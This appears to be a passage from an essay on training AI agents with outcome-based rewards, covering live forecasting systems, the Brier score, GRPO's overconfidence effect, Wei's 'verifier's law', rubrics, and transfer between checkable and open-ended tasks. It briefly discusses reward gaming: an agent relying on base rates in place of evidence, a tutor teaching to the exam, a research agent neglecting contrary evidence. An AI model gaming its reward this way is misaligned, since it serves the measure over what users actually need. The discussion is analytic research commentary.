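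*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs this as a daily cycle. At 20:00, the system gives an agent questions about events that should be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The agent must search the web at least once before giving a probability. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and trains on the stored runs. It leaves out questions whose outcomes it can't find. Han and colleagues collect an average of about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and aim to keep 500. They report that three open models became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that events they rated at 70% happened closer to 70% of the time.

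Forecasting rewards usually rely on the Brier score:

B = (p − z)²

Here p is the predicted probability, and z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is −B. An agent does best on average by giving the true probability. For example, if an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

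GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo this and train the agent to be overconfident. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one run in a group of two forecasts 0.7 while the other forecasts 1, the run with the better score gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference in their scores. The forecast of 1 scores better whenever the event happens, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Without the division, the less frequent but larger penalty for a confident mistake counts in full, and the average advantage of the forecast of 1 is −0.045.

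Several experiments report better forecasts after training on real outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that received its information in advance. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error fell by half. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket to train an agent that had to find its own evidence. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and the number of searches per run fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

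Afifi and colleagues interpret the fall as the agent learning to use evidence with more discipline, but it may instead have learned to rely on how often such events usually happen. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), warns that rewards based only on outcomes can encourage this under some training conditions, and notes that they give little information about which step of the agent's research helped. The Polymarket questions had already been settled, so Afifi and colleagues had to block pages published after each question's cutoff date, whereas in a live system like FutureWorld the answer doesn't exist yet when the agent makes its prediction.

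The main obstacle to training an agent on sales plans is that a plan changes what the company does, so only the plan it carries out gets a result. Forecasting avoids this because a forecast doesn't change the weather in Dallas, so a single outcome can score any number of forecasts. If a plan's result takes three months, the agent may also have changed so much that the reward applies to choices it would no longer make. Even for forecasts, *AlphaBet* (2026) notes that earlier methods mostly train on isolated predictions for a single date, not on research that continues as events unfold.

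### Consequences, verifiability and judgment

Silver and Sutton think AI in general should learn from rewards based on real outcomes. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. An AI tutor rated by teachers can learn only what teachers already recognize as good teaching. Silver and Sutton would instead base the tutor's reward on its students' exam results, and a health assistant's reward on measurements such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep. A neural network would select the measurements that fit each user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would be used to correct the selection over time.

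This would avoid some of the errors of judges, but a measured consequence can capture only part of what a task is for. A tutor rewarded for exam results may teach the exam and neglect conversation, for the same reason that the research agent neglects contrary evidence. A response to their paper, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts much of the proposal but rejects the idea that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about people's welfare. The proposal also gives no reward for the council's report unless someone acts on it and measures what happens.

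Jason Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He lists five conditions for easy verification: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked, not just accepted or rejected. He expects AI to master tasks that are easy to verify first, and to solve all of them that are solvable.

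Most of the results described so far fit this argument, but the forecasting experiments suggest that some conditions matter less than others. Models learned from outcomes that arrive slowly and depend partly on chance, probably because there were so many outcomes and nobody disputed them. Wei's own evidence, that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, is also weaker than it looks. As he says himself, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the lack of such benchmarks among those solved doesn't show that models can't learn hard-to-verify tasks.

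Researchers who work on rubrics reply that neither argument covers the tasks that rubrics make trainable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that they extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no verifiable signal and improve it where such a signal exists. It cites work in which using checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone.

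This reply is largely compatible with Wei's argument. Writing a rubric is work done in advance to make a task easier to verify, so success with rubrics supports his claim that verifiability matters. The reply conflicts more directly with Silver and Sutton, because a rubric is a human or machine judgment made before any consequences are observed. The DR Tulu agent's gains show that training on such judgments can improve an agent substantially. They can't show whether the judgments limit how much it can improve, because its benchmarks also score reports with rubrics. A discovery that the rubric's author would not recognize as valuable would get no credit in training or in the test.

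### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

If training agents on checkable tasks also improves them on uncheckable ones, the missing checks matter less. This is hard to test because the two kinds of training usually differ in both tasks and rewards. Yin and colleagues varied tasks and rewards separately when training a 4-billion-parameter base model. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same PPO settings. The prompts were mathematics problems, questions from General-Reasoner, or open-ended requests from conversations. The reward was either a check of the final answer or the score from a reward model trained on human preferences.

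They then tested each version on tasks that code can score and on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two replies:

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
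| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half conversation, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers improved conversation, but it raised AlpacaEval scores less than half as much as training on conversation did. More checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, although it used 46 times as many prompts and drew them from many subjects.

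Transfer from conversation to mathematics was nearly complete. The model trained on conversation, without reference answers, matched the mathematics model on MATH500. On the hardest competition problems it scored 11.7%, compared with 14.3% for the mathematics model, so a check still has some advantage where exact correctness is difficult.

These results probably overstate how much new skill the models learned. The untrained model was a base model that had not been trained to respond as an assistant, and almost any reinforcement learning may have helped it use abilities it already had. The open-ended scores also come from a model's preferences, which the reward model may share. Length and formatting don't seem to explain the gap, because it remained when Yin and colleagues used a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for both.

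The experiment tested single replies, and the evidence for agents is weaker. Shao and colleagues compared their agent with others trained mainly to find short, checkable answers. Their agent averaged 65.6 on the long-report benchmarks, while the others averaged between 10.3 and 50.0. The other agents started from different models and did not produce citations, which one benchmark counts heavily, so their training tasks are only one possible reason for the lower scores.

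Shao and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in the imitation stage of their training. Removing the long reports and keeping the short questions substantially lowered performance on long reports, while removing the short questions hardly changed it. Reinforcement learning on long reports alone then raised the agent's average on short questions from 58.0% to 61.3%, mostly through a gain of 7.1 points on questions that require browsing through websites. For this agent at least, training on work that only a judge could score improved results on checkable questions.
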